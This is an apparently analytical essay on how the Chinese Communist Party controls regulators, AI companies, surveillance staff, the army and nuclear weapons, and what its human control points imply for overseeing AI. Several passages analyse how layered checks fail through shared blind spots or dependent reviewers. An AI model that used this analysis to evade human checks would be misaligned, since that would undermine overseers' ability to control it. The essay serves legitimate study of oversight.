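# How the Chinese Communist Party controls powerful technologies, and what this means for the oversight of AI

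## The Party, the regulators and the AI companies

The Chinese Communist Party has ruled China since 1949 and has about 100 million members. Its own bodies direct the government, the courts and the army, an arrangement that scholars call the Party-state. The Party has had to control technologies that could have hurt it, including nuclear weapons and the internet. Political scientists, many of them Chinese, mostly attribute this control to officers, officials, managers and censors who answer to the Party and are posted wherever something might go wrong. AI has now come under the same system. A method for controlling people may not work on AI systems that carry out long tasks with nobody watching each step, and judging whether it will requires knowing who the Party relies on.

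### How the Party directs the state

China's cabinet, the State Council, oversees the ministries, which write regulations. Above them are the Party's central commissions, small groups of top leaders that each take charge of a field such as cyberspace, science or the economy. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the Carnegie analyst Matt Sheehan maps how the Party and state hierarchies fit together for AI. Ministries and agencies of similar rank have issued almost all the AI regulations, while the bodies above them give direction and approval but rarely get into the detail. Sheehan nonetheless says the Party holds the real power and exercises it through direct reporting lines or through the Party committees inside state organisations.

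Party commissions are made up of leaders with other jobs, so they need a permanent staff, and the Party has sometimes used a state agency to provide one. The best example is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which serves as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Party body. According to Asia Society's *Technology* (2024), the CAC works under both the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, so a company dealing with it has little reason to distinguish between the Party and the government. In March 2023 the leadership used the same design for science, announcing a Central Science and Technology Commission with its office in the Ministry of Science and Technology. The Asia Society judges that this weakened the State Council relative to the Party centre under Xi Jinping, the Party's leader.

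The Party reinforces formal reporting lines by also choosing the people who fill the posts. Its Organisation Department, in effect a personnel office for the whole political system, selects or vets candidates for senior posts. Outside the ministries, it names the Party secretaries and presidents of four elite engineering universities, including Beihang and the Harbin Institute of Technology. Officials who owe their current job to the Party, and hope to get their next one from it, will often act without waiting for an order. Officials also hold several posts at once. Zhuang Rongwen, who has run the CAC since 2018, directs the cyberspace commission's office and is a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Above him is Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who reportedly took over from Xi as chair of the commission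 in 2023.

### Who does what about AI

The CAC leads on rules for public AI services. It has written and enforced binding regulations on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, and developers must submit their models to it before or soon after release. For years it worried mainly about the political risk of what a model might say to the public. Sheehan finds that over the past two years or so, the CAC and its subordinate bodies have also taken up cyberattacks, AI agents and loss of control, where people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

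The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the industrial uses of AI and the related technical standards. It co-signs the CAC's regulations, and its institutes do much of the technical work behind them. In April 2026, it and nine other agencies issued trial measures on the ethics review of AI research, which Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes.

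The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning commission, steers the economy and has a large say over funding. Top leaders apparently put the NDRC in charge of coordinating AI policy across the ministries after ChatGPT appeared, though they never announced this. It also leads on "AI+", the State Council's plan for spreading AI through the economy.

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's main civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence agency. Its work on AI includes taking part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities, but little else about that work is public. Its minister, Chen Yixin, has written about AI as both a danger to Party rule and a help to the police.

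The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, commands the armed forces. Since 2018, its science and technology arm has run "rapid response groups" in cities such as Shenzhen and Xi'an. These groups watch for commercial breakthroughs and connect them to military users. The Asia Society found signs in open records that the groups kept working through the recent purges of the army.

The balance among the agencies has shifted before. From 2017 to early 2020 the Ministry of Science and Technology was the key agency and regulation was minimal, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). By 2023 the CAC was the clear leader, though the Carnegie Endowment (2023) thought its position might weaken once regulation moved beyond online content. That has only partly happened. The NDRC has gained influence, but the CAC is still the main regulator and has itself started regulating subjects beyond online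 content. The Asia Society calls the system "fragmented by design", and no Chinese body both specialises in the risks of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and has authority over the security services, industry and the army.

### The companies

Companies build most of China's leading models, and several of these companies are only a few years old. Seven come up repeatedly. The revenue figures below are annualized from recent monthly revenue and come from China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). They are based partly on estimates by the research firm Rhodium Group and partly on what the companies told investors.

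| Developer | Models | Owners | Annualised AI revenue, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Doubao | Private; a fund under the CAC has a small stake | about $4bn |
| Alibaba | Qwen | Public shareholders (New York and Hong Kong) | $2.4bn |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM | Public shareholders (Hong Kong) | $1.8bn |
| Moonshot | Kimi | Private; Alibaba is a backer | $1bn |
| MiniMax | M series | Public shareholders (Hong Kong) | $0.8bn |
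| DeepSeek | V series | Its founder, with Tencent, the battery maker CATL and state investors | $0.5bn |
| Tencent | Hunyuan | Public shareholders (Hong Kong) | no estimate |

The six figures add up to about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Investors have based their valuations on something other than present revenue. Dina (2026), in *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months*, put Zhipu's valuation at $80 billion in June. Alibaba backs Moonshot, according to the newswire report *Chinas neuer KI-Riese Moonshot AI fordert US-Dominanz heraus* (2026). Moonshot reached a valuation of $35 billion in July and was planning to list in Hong Kong, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline gives the figure in Singapore dollars. Moonshot's Kimi K3 model had just come close to the best American models.

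The Chinese developers look much stronger when measured by use. OpenRouter is a service that lets programmers send requests to many different models. In the last full week of November, Chinese models there handled about 166 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, against 14 trillion for American models. *【数智周报】DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码*, a weekly news digest from 钛媒体, gives these figures and ranks a DeepSeek model first and a Tencent model second. The count leaves out everyone who buys directly from a developer, so it is probably a better guide to price than to quality. On December 4 MiniMax released M4, which came first among open models in several tests of programming and computer use. Alibaba released a smaller Qwen model the same day with open weights, meaning that its parameters are published and anyone can run or alter it without the developer.

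Ownership can change quickly, as it did at DeepSeek. The hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for the company at first. DeepSeek took outside money only in June 2026, in a round of over $7 billion. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, reported that Liang personally put in a controlling share, and Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, read the deal as securing his hold. A second round, in October, raised nearly $16 billion. According to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, as summarised in 凤凰网's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), state investors including China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life supplied 27 percent of the money, up from 2 percent in the first round.

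The state's investment in DeepSeek's second funding round appears to fall well short of a takeover. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports from company registration records that the vehicle pooling the second-round money holds 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, at a valuation of about $92 billion. If stakes in the vehicle are proportional to the money invested, the state's part comes to less than 5 percent of the company. A small holding can still matter. The CAC fund's stake in ByteDance is a "golden share", a state shareholding of often about 1 percent that brings a board seat or a veto.

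How far the companies act on the state's behalf is disputed. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, object to the usual view of Chinese AI governance as top-down, with little room for others to take the initiative. Liang's position at DeepSeek fits their objection fairly well, at least on ownership. But ownership is only one way to control a company, and in China it may not be the main one.

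### Human control points

A *human control point* is a step at which a particular person who answers to the Party must approve something, can stop it, or will be punished if it goes wrong. This is a working label, and scholars of Chinese politics have their own terms for such arrangements. An editor at a Chinese news site meets all three conditions: she must approve a post before it is published, she can block it, and she loses her job if it causes trouble. She need not be a Party member, as long as officials can make sure she is punished for a mistake. Any one of the three conditions is enough to make a control point. The site's owner may never read a single post, but he could lose his licence over a bad one, so he has good reason to hire cautious editors.

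Regulators can also punish a company well after it has acted. In mid-2021 the ride-hailing company DiDi sold shares in New York. No regulator had required formal approval beforehand, but the CAC then declared retroactively that the sale had needed a cybersecurity review. It blocked DiDi's app and stopped new registrations while it investigated, and DiDi eventually left the exchange. The case gave other companies a reason to consult regulators before acting.

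Many approval steps fall outside the definition of a human control point. DeepSeek, for example, has an ethics committee that must approve the open-weight release of any model at or above the second level of the company's risk scale. A committee that answers only to Liang is part of ordinary company management. It becomes a human control point only if its members, or Liang, would have to account to the Party for the releases they approve.

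The editor is useful because posts wait until she has read them, and she can usually tell what is wrong with them.

### Reading the evidence

Evidence about such people comes in several forms, and each can mislead. Laws and regulations set out what officials may demand, but they are a poor guide to how often officials demand it, and some arrangements are never published. The NDRC's coordinating role is one such arrangement. Sheehan has heard that one of its vice-chairs leads a cross-government working group, but writes that he cannot confirm it. Interviews fill these gaps, but the samples are small and the speakers will not give their names. Leaked records, such as a company's internal instructions to its censors, are closer to daily practice, but they usually cover one firm in one period, and outsiders cannot know what the leaker left out.

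Experiments let researchers study censorship without relying on anyone's account of it. They can publish posts that differ in a single respect and count which ones disappear, or put the same political question to a Chinese AI model and a foreign one and compare the answers. Such experiments can show that a topic is being suppressed, but they cannot easily show who wanted it suppressed. A model may avoid a subject because of an official rule, because an engineer was cautious, or because censors had already removed some of the text it learned from. Official essays, in Party journals or under a minister's name, are weak evidence of what happens but fairly good evidence of what the leadership wants officials to think.

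Public statements by Chinese scholars and executives need the most care to interpret. The authorities keep strict control over the media, universities and online speech, as The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* recounts, and the constitution rules out any challenge to the Party's monopoly on power. A censor may cut a passage, or the author may leave it out beforehand, and readers can't tell which happened. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* also takes seriously the possibility that prominent people repeat a message on instruction, whether or not they believe it. But it argues that experts have considerable leeway where the top leaders have not yet settled on a view, and that what they choose to say then is some indication of what they think. AI risk has been one such subject. In 2022 Zhang Bo, a founder of the AI field in China, told the internet conference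 in Wuzhen, which the CAC hosts, that people had "already lost control" of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary.

A speaker's job also matters. Zhang is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products. Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen, who also warn about AI, lead state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai, so when either calls for more safety research, he is partly calling for work that his own institution might do. Their words can be compared with their laboratories' work. Logogram credits Zhou's laboratory with much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities and finds little safety research at Huang's. Executives have products to sell. MiniMax's Yan Junjie was making a sales pitch, whether or not it was true, when he told business partners in December 2026 that M4 was very probably the best model in China.

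Chinese discussion of AI risk seems unlikely to be just a show for foreigners, although some foreign readers dismiss all of it as one. Most of the statements in Logogram's collection are in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many are speeches to Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. What experts tell officials in private is harder to assess. The Party has long let intellectuals shape policy through internal channels, and an expert's published views may be the mildest version of what officials have already heard.

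## Why the Party divides control among many people

A leader who wants to watch 1.4 billion people needs others to do it for him. Economists call the leader the principal and the people working for him his agents. The agents have their own aims and know things he doesn't, so they may ignore an order, or carry it out badly and report that all went well. An agent with guns or secret files may also become a rival. Guarding against one of these dangers can make another worse. For example, if the leader keeps the police too weak to plot against him, they will probably be unable to protect him.

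Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, centers his account of Chinese surveillance on the danger of creating a rival to the ruling party. If one large agency does all the spying, as the Stasi did in East Germany, it could threaten the party itself, he told Parete (2024) in *China's Sentinel State*.

### Dividing the watchers

The Party divides surveillance among several agencies and many civilians, an arrangement Pei calls "distributed surveillance". The Ministry of Public Security runs the ordinary police, and its political branch does most of the spying on Chinese citizens. The Ministry of State Security plays a smaller part at home, mainly against ethnic minorities and people with suspected foreign connections. *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy* (Pei, 2024) estimates that there are 60,000 to 100,000 political police officers, or one for every 14,000 to 23,000 people.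 The Stasi, by comparison, had one full-time employee for every 165 East Germans.

The Party relies heavily on informants. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), Pei estimates that 9.8 to 15.4 million people serve as general informants, mostly without pay, and says that the police also recruit their own. The authorities keep 7.3 to 12.7 million people on two blacklists. Pei told Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, that only about 3 percent of the information from general informants concerns people the Party regards as enemies. The rest alerts officials to possible trouble in society at large.

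The Party also watches the agencies through its political-legal committees, which oversee domestic security at every level of the state. Pei finds nothing like them in the Soviet bloc. A city's state security bureau takes operational guidance from the MSS hierarchy but also reports to the local Party organisation, and the two jointly vet and appoint its chief officers. A bureau chief who wanted to misuse his files would therefore have to deceive both.

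Pei's totals are rough. He pieced them together from yearbooks and police gazetteers, in which local governments describe their own accomplishments, and police units have reason to overstate how many informants they have recruited. His figure for the political police is based on a few localities, but the gap with East Germany is so large that even a fivefold error would not close it. His explanation of the gap is harder to check. The Party may have kept its secret police small because it feared creating a Chinese Stasi, as he argues, but it may also have wanted to save money, since unpaid informants cost less than officers.

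Pei also describes the system's drawbacks. It looks for known threats and cannot foresee unknown ones. When people protested against the Covid lockdowns on a Saturday in late 2022, officials in Shanghai waited for instructions from Beijing, where the Politburo was not meeting, which gave the protests hours to spread. WBUR (2024) reports that domestic security spending rose twenty-fourfold between 1991 and 2020, though the economy also grew enormously in those years. Local governments pay about 85 percent of the bill, and many are now short of money. Pei thinks the system might not cope if another 1 percent of the population turned to protest.

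### Paired posts and personal liability

The Party relies on its own hierarchy, which runs alongside the government's, and on officials' fear for their careers to secure obedience, because dividing work among agencies does not ensure it. The head of a county's government, for example, is also its deputy Party secretary and so ranks below the Party secretary. The army similarly pairs its commanders with political commissars.

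In *Campaign-Style Mobilization as a Mechanism of Governance in China*, the Stanford sociologist Zhou Xueguang explains why officials in such posts are so attentive to their superiors. He compares them with the officials in Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, who follow written rules and can use them to protect themselves. A Chinese official has much less of this protection. His promotion depends on his superior's opinion of him, and his superior can overrule him at any time. He therefore cultivates patrons and avoids risks in ordinary times, but acts quickly once he knows what the leadership wants.

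Zhou Li'an, an economist at Peking University, describes officials as having more freedom. He sees Chinese government as a chain of "administrative contracting", in which each level sets targets for the one below, which must find most of the money itself and can choose its own methods. Zhou (2019) writes in *Understanding China* that superiors then judge the result, with little attention to whether anyone followed the rules. They also hold an official responsible for whatever happens in his area, so a county head cannot excuse a riot by saying it was another department's business.

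This freedom is conditional. Superiors step in when there is a crisis, and they delegate less from the start where a mistake could lead to revolt. Zhou Li'an gives the example of the imperial courts, where magistrates settled quarrels over land and marriage largely as they saw fit, but the Board of Punishment in the capital had to confirm a death sentence. The two Zhous differ over how much discretion officials have, perhaps partly because they have different subjects in mind. An official attracting factories has far more discretion than one dealing with a banned religious group.

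### Why officials hide bad news

Personal liability makes officials careful, but it also gives them a reason to conceal what went wrong. Zhou Xueguang illustrates this with an episode from 1768 described by the historian Philip Kuhn. Rumours spread that sorcerers were stealing people's souls. Local officials judged, correctly, that the cases were isolated and had no political meaning, but they still had to decide whether to tell the emperor. They might look foolish if they reported the rumours, or later be charged with hiding a rebellion if they didn't. Many kept quiet. The emperor found out, concluded that they were covering up a plot, and punished officials until the whole bureaucracy was hunting for ringleaders, though by November it was clear that there were none.

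The same incentives had much worse results in the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt from 1958 to industrialise rapidly. Local officials exaggerated their harvests to please the centre, which believed them and took its usual share of the reported grain. This was a larger share of the real harvest and, with the Leap's other policies, caused a famine that killed about thirty million people.

In The China Project's *How the Chinese Communist Party controls data* (2022), the political scientist Jeremy Wallace describes the annual score sheets that superiors use to grade local officials. He and his assistants found about 35 of these sheets. One might give 15 points out of 100 for economic development, 10 for tax revenue and 3 for environmental protection. Some targets, such as preventing unrest, carry a veto, so an official who fails one loses his promotion however well he does on the rest. Officials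 neglect the "soft" targets, worth a few points each, when they conflict with growth.

Superiors get most of these figures from the officials they are grading. In *Juking the Stats*, Wallace (2014) looked for signs of cheating by comparing provinces' reported economic growth with growth in their electricity use, which attracts little attention. The two normally move together. In years when a province changed its Party secretary or governor, reported growth was about one percentage point higher relative to electricity use than in other years. This result is only suggestive, because it misses the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance in three of his four versions of the annual analysis, but quarterly data show much the same pattern.

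Industrial accident figures show cruder signs of false reporting. The centre set provinces a limit on accidents, and Wallace found that many provinces reported totals just under it and almost none just over. The limit also reduced the real number of accidents, so a target backed by punishment can work even while it leads to false reports.

Scholars disagree about how much the leaders mind being deceived. Wallace argues that for decades they deliberately looked at only a few numbers, which left local officials free to pursue growth in ways the leaders preferred not to know about. Thornton, reviewing Wallace's book *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts*, calls this perhaps his most controversial claim. Other scholars think that Beijing watched local experiments closely and learned from them. If Wallace is right, the leaders chose some of their ignorance and would not necessarily welcome better reporting.

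### Campaigns

When leaders decide that routine administration has failed, they often turn to campaign-style enforcement, a short and intense drive to enforce rules that officials apply loosely at other times. Before the 2008 Olympics, the province where Zhou Xueguang was doing fieldwork sent officials to every township in the areas around Beijing, and counties sent theirs to every village, where they stayed for months to keep order. Such a drive works because every official knows that his superiors are now watching one thing and will no longer accept excuses.

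Campaigns use a lot of resources and distort judgement. Officials go too far to prove their zeal, and some use the campaign to settle scores. In 1768 the emperor complained that if he was strict in one or two cases, all his officials rushed to be strict. Zhou Xueguang expects campaigns to be short for these reasons, and to lose force as they become more frequent. *Recentralization and the long-lasting effect of campaign-style enforcement* qualifies this with data on environmental enforcement from 2014 to 2016, when central officials summoned local leaders to account for violations. Compliance lasted longer where the centre had also taken back authority from local governments.

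Loose enforcement between campaigns can be useful to the state. The political scientist Vivian Zhan says that officials, companies and citizens feel pressure to comply because they can't tell when enforcement will come (Current Digest of the Chinese Press, 2026). She adds that the practice encourages corruption and weakens trust in institutions. The CAC's retroactive action against DiDi fits her description of unpredictable enforcement well.

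### Divisions that nobody planned

Some divisions in the Chinese state were not designed. The American political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg argued in the 1980s that authority below the very top was fragmented, and that much of the fragmentation was a by-product of the rank system and the economic reforms. Many projects needed the agreement of several bodies, none of which could command the others. Each in effect had a veto, so they bargained. The reforms also let local governments raise money outside the central budget, which made them less responsive to Beijing.

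The evidence for this model, known as "fragmented authoritarianism", is partial, as Lieberthal himself pointed out in the introduction to *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton, 1992). Foreign scholars had interviewed mostly economic officials, and nobody had gained access to the security services. The model may also be out of date. *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (2021) describes how Xi has pushed reforms through by strengthening the Party centre's power to coordinate, whereas Deng Xiaoping's government left more to local trial and error. Some scholars now want to replace the model.

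The political scientist Jinghan Zeng argues that China's AI strategy is much less coherent than foreigners suppose, and that ministries, local governments and companies pursue their own interests in its name. DigiChina's *In China, Planning Towards AI Policy Paralysis* (2020) reported that at least fifteen central agencies helped draft the national AI plan of 2017, and warned that frightened officials competing for control of AI might find it safest to do nothing. That forecast was wrong about public AI services, where the CAC took the lead and wrote binding rules, but it has been more accurate about hazards that belong to no single agency.

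Whether the division of control is planned matters for safety, because a veto is a useful check only if the person holding it examines whether the project is dangerous. Agencies that bargain over a project may stop it because each wants something, without any of them having considered the danger.

### What several checks can catch

Dividing control among several people catches more violations when each person checks independently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five people examine every item before release and each catches 60 percent of violations. If they work independently, a violation gets through only when all five miss it, and the chance of that is 0.4^5, or about 1 percent. If only the first person examines the item and the other four sign after reading his report, the form still has five signatures, but 40 percent of violations get through.

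The benefit also shrinks if the examiners all miss the same kind of violation, even when they work separately. Suppose a tenth of violations are of a kind that none of the five can recognise. Each person can still catch 60 percent of all violations by catching two thirds of the familiar ones. Together they catch almost all of the familiar ones but none of the others, so about 10 percent of violations get through, ten times as many as before. Adding a sixth person with the same training would hardly help.

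Adding independent checks also blocks more harmless items. If each of five people wrongly blocks 5 percent of harmless items, about 23 percent of them never appear, because the chance of passing all five checks is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 percent.

| Arrangement | Violations that get through | Harmless items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent checks | about 1% | about 23% |
| One check and four people who sign its report | 40% | 5% |
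| Five separate checks that share a blind spot | about 10% | about 23% |

Because most items are harmless, false alarms soon outnumber the violations caught. Among 10,000 items with 100 violations, five independent checks would stop 99 of the violations and about 2,240 harmless items. That may be acceptable to an official who will lose his job over one missed violation and will hear nothing about the harmless items, but less so to one whose performance score depends on economic growth.

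The Chinese system probably has fewer independent checks than its number of agencies suggests. In much of the distributed surveillance Pei describes, different agencies watch different targets, which widens coverage but doesn't provide a second look at the same target. When several officials do examine the same thing, they often depend on the same superior and wait for him to show what he wants. During a campaign, they may stop using their own judgement altogether.

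An outside check can expose problems that official figures understate, as it did with Beijing's air. On one day in October 2011, the American embassy's monitor went off the top of its scale while the city's official estimate was "slightly polluted". The city had been measuring larger particles and had moved its monitoring stations towards the cleaner suburbs. Embassy staff did not depend on anyone in the Beijing government for promotion, and residents could see the smog for themselves. The government later adopted the measure of finer particles and made a serious effort to clean the air, which had improved a good deal by 2019.

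### Five predictions about AI developers

Except for Zeng, these scholars mostly explained how policemen, county officials and ministries behave. Applying their reasoning to AI companies assumes that founders and engineers respond to similar pressures. If they do, five predictions follow, and evidence about Chinese developers could refute any of them.

Developers are likely to obey rules most closely when breaches are visible and a named person is punished for them. The officials Wallace describes worked hard on targets their superiors could count and neglected the soft ones. Any user can photograph a chatbot's answer about the 1989 Tiananmen protests and post it, but outsiders can't see that a company skipped a safety test. Developers are therefore likely to follow rules on political answers, where experiments can measure compliance, more strictly than rules on internal testing. Filtering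 answers may also be cheaper than testing, so the comparison should use rules that cost about the same to follow. The prediction is wrong if companies follow rules as closely when breaches are hidden as when they are visible, or if they keep breaking visible rules after officials have punished the people responsible.

Companies will probably also do less about hazards that the Party has not called a security matter, because nobody loses a promotion over them and a surveillance system that looks for known threats will miss them. The timing of companies' work on loss of control can test this prediction. The CAC has only recently taken up the problem, so companies' work on it should grow mainly after officials named it. Heavy spending beforehand would count against the prediction, especially if a company spent more than foreign rivals that were also under no such pressure.

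Pei's remarks on surveillance abroad suggest that a developer will restrict its Chinese service more than the version it sells to foreigners, because outside China the Party has far less leverage over people and no network of cells and neighbourhood committees. This prediction is weakened by the fact that the founder usually still lives in China and can be punished there for what his company does elsewhere. Open weights also make the comparison harder, since people everywhere download the same file with whatever political training went into it. The clearest evidence would come from services that a company runs itself. The prediction would be wrong if the company kept the same restrictions abroad when removing them would be cheap and would please customers.

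Developers can be expected to lose some of their freedom to publish models once the Chinese state treats those models as security assets. This prediction follows from Zhou Li'an's point about death sentences, that the centre delegates less when a mistake would be more dangerous. Chinese companies now publish the weights of very capable models, but this contradicts the prediction only if the state already treats those models as security assets. Evidence of that status has to come from something other than restrictions on publishing, such as an export licensing rule or limits on engineers' travel, because otherwise the argument is circular. The prediction would fail if the state clearly gave the best models that status and developers went on releasing them as freely as before.

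The last prediction is that human sign-off will survive where automation would be cheaper. One reason to expect this, given by Pei, is that machines have blind spots. A mask can defeat a camera and aluminium foil can hide a phone, so on sensitive dates the authorities may still assign five people to watch one man. That reason weakens as the machines improve. Personal liability is a different reason that does not weaken, because officials can dismiss or jail an editor but not a filter. The two explanations predict different outcomes only where software is already at least as accurate as the staff. If regulators in such a case let a company remove its reviewers and name nobody to answer for the software's mistakes, liability was not what had kept the reviewers in their jobs. Many countries also require a doctor or an engineer to sign for work that a machine could do, so sign-off in China would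 be evidence about the Party only if its requirements went further than theirs.

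## Party control of the army and nuclear weapons

The Party had an army more than twenty years before it governed China, and it has worried about losing control of that army from the start. In 1927, after a failed uprising, Mao Zedong regrouped his remaining troops at the village of Sanwan and put a Party branch in every company. Two years later, a Party meeting at Gutian declared that the army's job was to carry out the Party's political tasks. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) still belongs to the Party rather than to the state. When China tested its first nuclear device in 1964, the Party leadership already had decades of experience in controlling an army.

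### Commanders and commissars

Each large unit of the PLA has two leaders of equal rank. The commander runs training and operations. The political commissar runs political education and has a large say over promotions, discipline and the vetting of people in sensitive posts. Battalions and companies have political officers with less senior titles. The unit's Party committee makes major decisions. Both leaders sit on it, usually with the commissar as secretary and the commander as his deputy. In an emergency the commander may act alone within his own area of responsibility, but he must account to the committee afterwards.

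A commissar meets all three conditions for a human control point, since he takes part in approving decisions, can object to them and shares the blame. He can also slow decisions down. The Soviet Union stopped its commissars from sharing command in October 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad, because it wanted one person in charge of each unit. In the PLA, commanders still share command with commissars.

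Outsiders cannot easily observe how closely a commissar checks his commander. The two work side by side, depend on the same superiors for promotion, and suffer if their unit looks bad. They have good reason to watch each other, but about as much reason to agree on what they report.

The Central Military Commission (CMC) heads the armed forces. Formally, the Party and the state each have a commission, but the two have the same members. The Defence Ministry deals mainly with foreign armies and does not command troops. Under the rules, the CMC's chairman makes the final decisions. Xi has held that post since 2012, and for most of that time he has been the only civilian on a commission of senior officers. Civilian control of the army therefore depends heavily on him, despite the Party committees at lower levels.

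### Who can release a nuclear weapon

Specialists distinguish between negative control of nuclear weapons, which ensures that nobody can use a weapon without a valid order, and positive control, which ensures that the weapon works when the order comes. The two aims conflict because any lock that prevents unauthorized use might also delay authorized use.

China has prioritized negative control of its nuclear weapons, meaning the prevention of unauthorized use, according to Fiona Cunningham's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (2019). Cunningham, a political scientist, drew on officers' textbooks, official histories and military newspapers. She traces the priority to 1967 regulations that put the missile force's development, deployment and operations directly under the Central Military Commission (CMC). The army, navy and air force take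 orders through regional commands, but the nuclear missile units never have.

The steps from a decision to a launch are only partly public, and some of them are educated guesses.

| Step | Who acts | Basis for the account |
|---|---|---|
| Authorising a higher alert or the use of weapons | Top leaders on the CMC and the Politburo Standing Committee | A 2015 book from the army's Academy of Military Science |
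| Sending warheads out of storage | The central depot, on orders from the CMC and Politburo | Research by Mark Stokes, published in 2010 |
| Handling warheads at the missile units | Equipment inspection units | Cunningham's inference, citing a 2004 missile force textbook |
| Passing on the order to fire | The CMC's joint operations centre, then Rocket Force headquarters, the missile base and the units below it | Cunningham's inference |
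| Unlocking the weapon | Unknown; probably a technical lock on the weapon | Inference from China's request for American help with locks in the 1990s |

Xi leads both of the bodies that must authorise the use of nuclear weapons. No public rule sets out how their members would vote, whether he could decide alone, or who would decide if he were dead. Cunningham found no evidence that the leaders have given lower-ranking officers advance permission to fire if Beijing is destroyed.

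The second step has done the most to prevent unauthorised use. On this account, most of the warheads are kept in peacetime in a depot tunnelled into a mountain in Shaanxi province, while the missiles are with their brigades elsewhere in the country. A brigade commander who went mad or joined a coup would have missiles but no warheads. The depot has the same rank as a missile base, and Chinese organisations of equal rank generally cannot give each other orders. A base commander would therefore probably have to go through Beijing to get a warhead, though this is an inference from the ranks.

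The Party kept storing its nuclear warheads apart from the missiles even after it had probably acquired technical locks. Cunningham treats this as evidence of how much the leaders value control, because the locks made separate storage redundant and storing the warheads this way makes it harder for the force to survive a surprise attack.

The missile force has three levels of alert. At the lowest, its normal state, missiles and warheads are kept apart. At the second, units prepare to carry out a launch order, and at the third they are ready to do so. As far as outsiders know, the force has gone on alert in a crisis only once. In October 1969, when war with the Soviet Union looked possible, Marshal Lin Biao, who was directing the army, put all of it on alert, including the few nuclear missile units. By some Chinese accounts, Mao learned of the order only after Lin had issued it. Lin's intentions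 are still unclear, and China's missiles could not reach a Soviet city at the time. But this happened two years after the regulations that were supposed to give the CMC strict control, which suggests that those rules did little to restrain Lin in a crisis.

### Silos, submarines and higher alert

Keeping the warheads in a mountain works best for a small force of mobile missiles that will fire only after China has been hit. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. In 1974 the army began building a system to detect nuclear explosions, and by the late 1980s it had a ground-based network. Leaders did not have to decide within minutes, because they could wait for proof of an attack before bringing out the surviving warheads and retaliating.

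The force has changed since then. In 2021 American researchers using satellite photographs found about 320 missile silos under construction in three large fields in the north and west of China. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 operational warheads by mid-2024, and its 2025 report on the Chinese military judged that the PLA had probably loaded more than a hundred of the new silos with missiles. Those missiles need not have warheads on them, but the silos give China a reason to keep them there. An enemy can aim at a fixed silo in advance, and a missile whose warhead is stored hundreds of kilometres away is likely to be destroyed before anyone can use it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute said in 2024 that China might have begun to keep a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime.

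Submarines are even harder to fit into the old arrangement. A submarine on patrol cannot collect a warhead from Shaanxi, so it must carry armed missiles to deter an attack. If an attack cuts a land-based missile unit's communications, an officer can drive there with the order, but nobody can do that for a submarine in the open ocean. Cunningham thinks China's leaders might therefore consider giving crews advance authority to fire, which would leave the decision to a few officers whom Beijing could not reach. She did not know whether the submarines would carry warheads in peacetime. The Pentagon has since reported near-continuous patrols, which would make most sense if they do.

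The third strain comes from launch on warning, the practice of firing when sensors detect incoming missiles, before any have landed. Chinese military textbooks from 2013 and 2015 raised it as an option. Some Chinese strategists doubted that it was compatible with China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and others thought it left too little margin for a false alarm. Cunningham expected China to need about another decade to get the satellites that would make it practical. China moved faster than that. The Pentagon's 2025 report credits it with early-warning satellites that could alert a command centre within three or four minutes of a launch.

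If, to use invented numbers, a real attack came once in a thousand years and a convincing false alarm once in fifty, there would be twenty false alarms for every attack. A leader who launched missiles in response to every alarm would nearly always be starting a nuclear war by mistake. Waiting for an explosion before launching removes almost all of this risk, but a country that relies on missiles in silos may fear that they would be destroyed before it could use them.

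### Faster decisions and Party approval

Automation has so far mostly helped the Party to control its missiles. After 1973 the leadership assigned the missile force to develop an automated command system for the whole army. In a 1985 test, a microcomputer that could process Chinese characters relayed a commander's spoken orders. By about 1998 every missile unit had a system that let distant superiors watch launch preparations by live video and let headquarters send orders directly to a launch company, bypassing the levels in between. Such a system is useful to leaders who distrust their mid-level officers, because they no longer depend on those officers to report honestly or pass on orders.

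AI could take over a different part of the work, judging what is happening and how to respond. A missile from the American Midwest takes about half an hour to reach China. If warning takes four minutes, and sending the order and launching take ten (a guess), the leaders have about a quarter of an hour to gather, believe the warning and agree on a response. Software that sorts signals and proposes responses would save some of that time. Removing human approval would save more, but the Party would then give up the decision it has guarded most closely since the 1960s.

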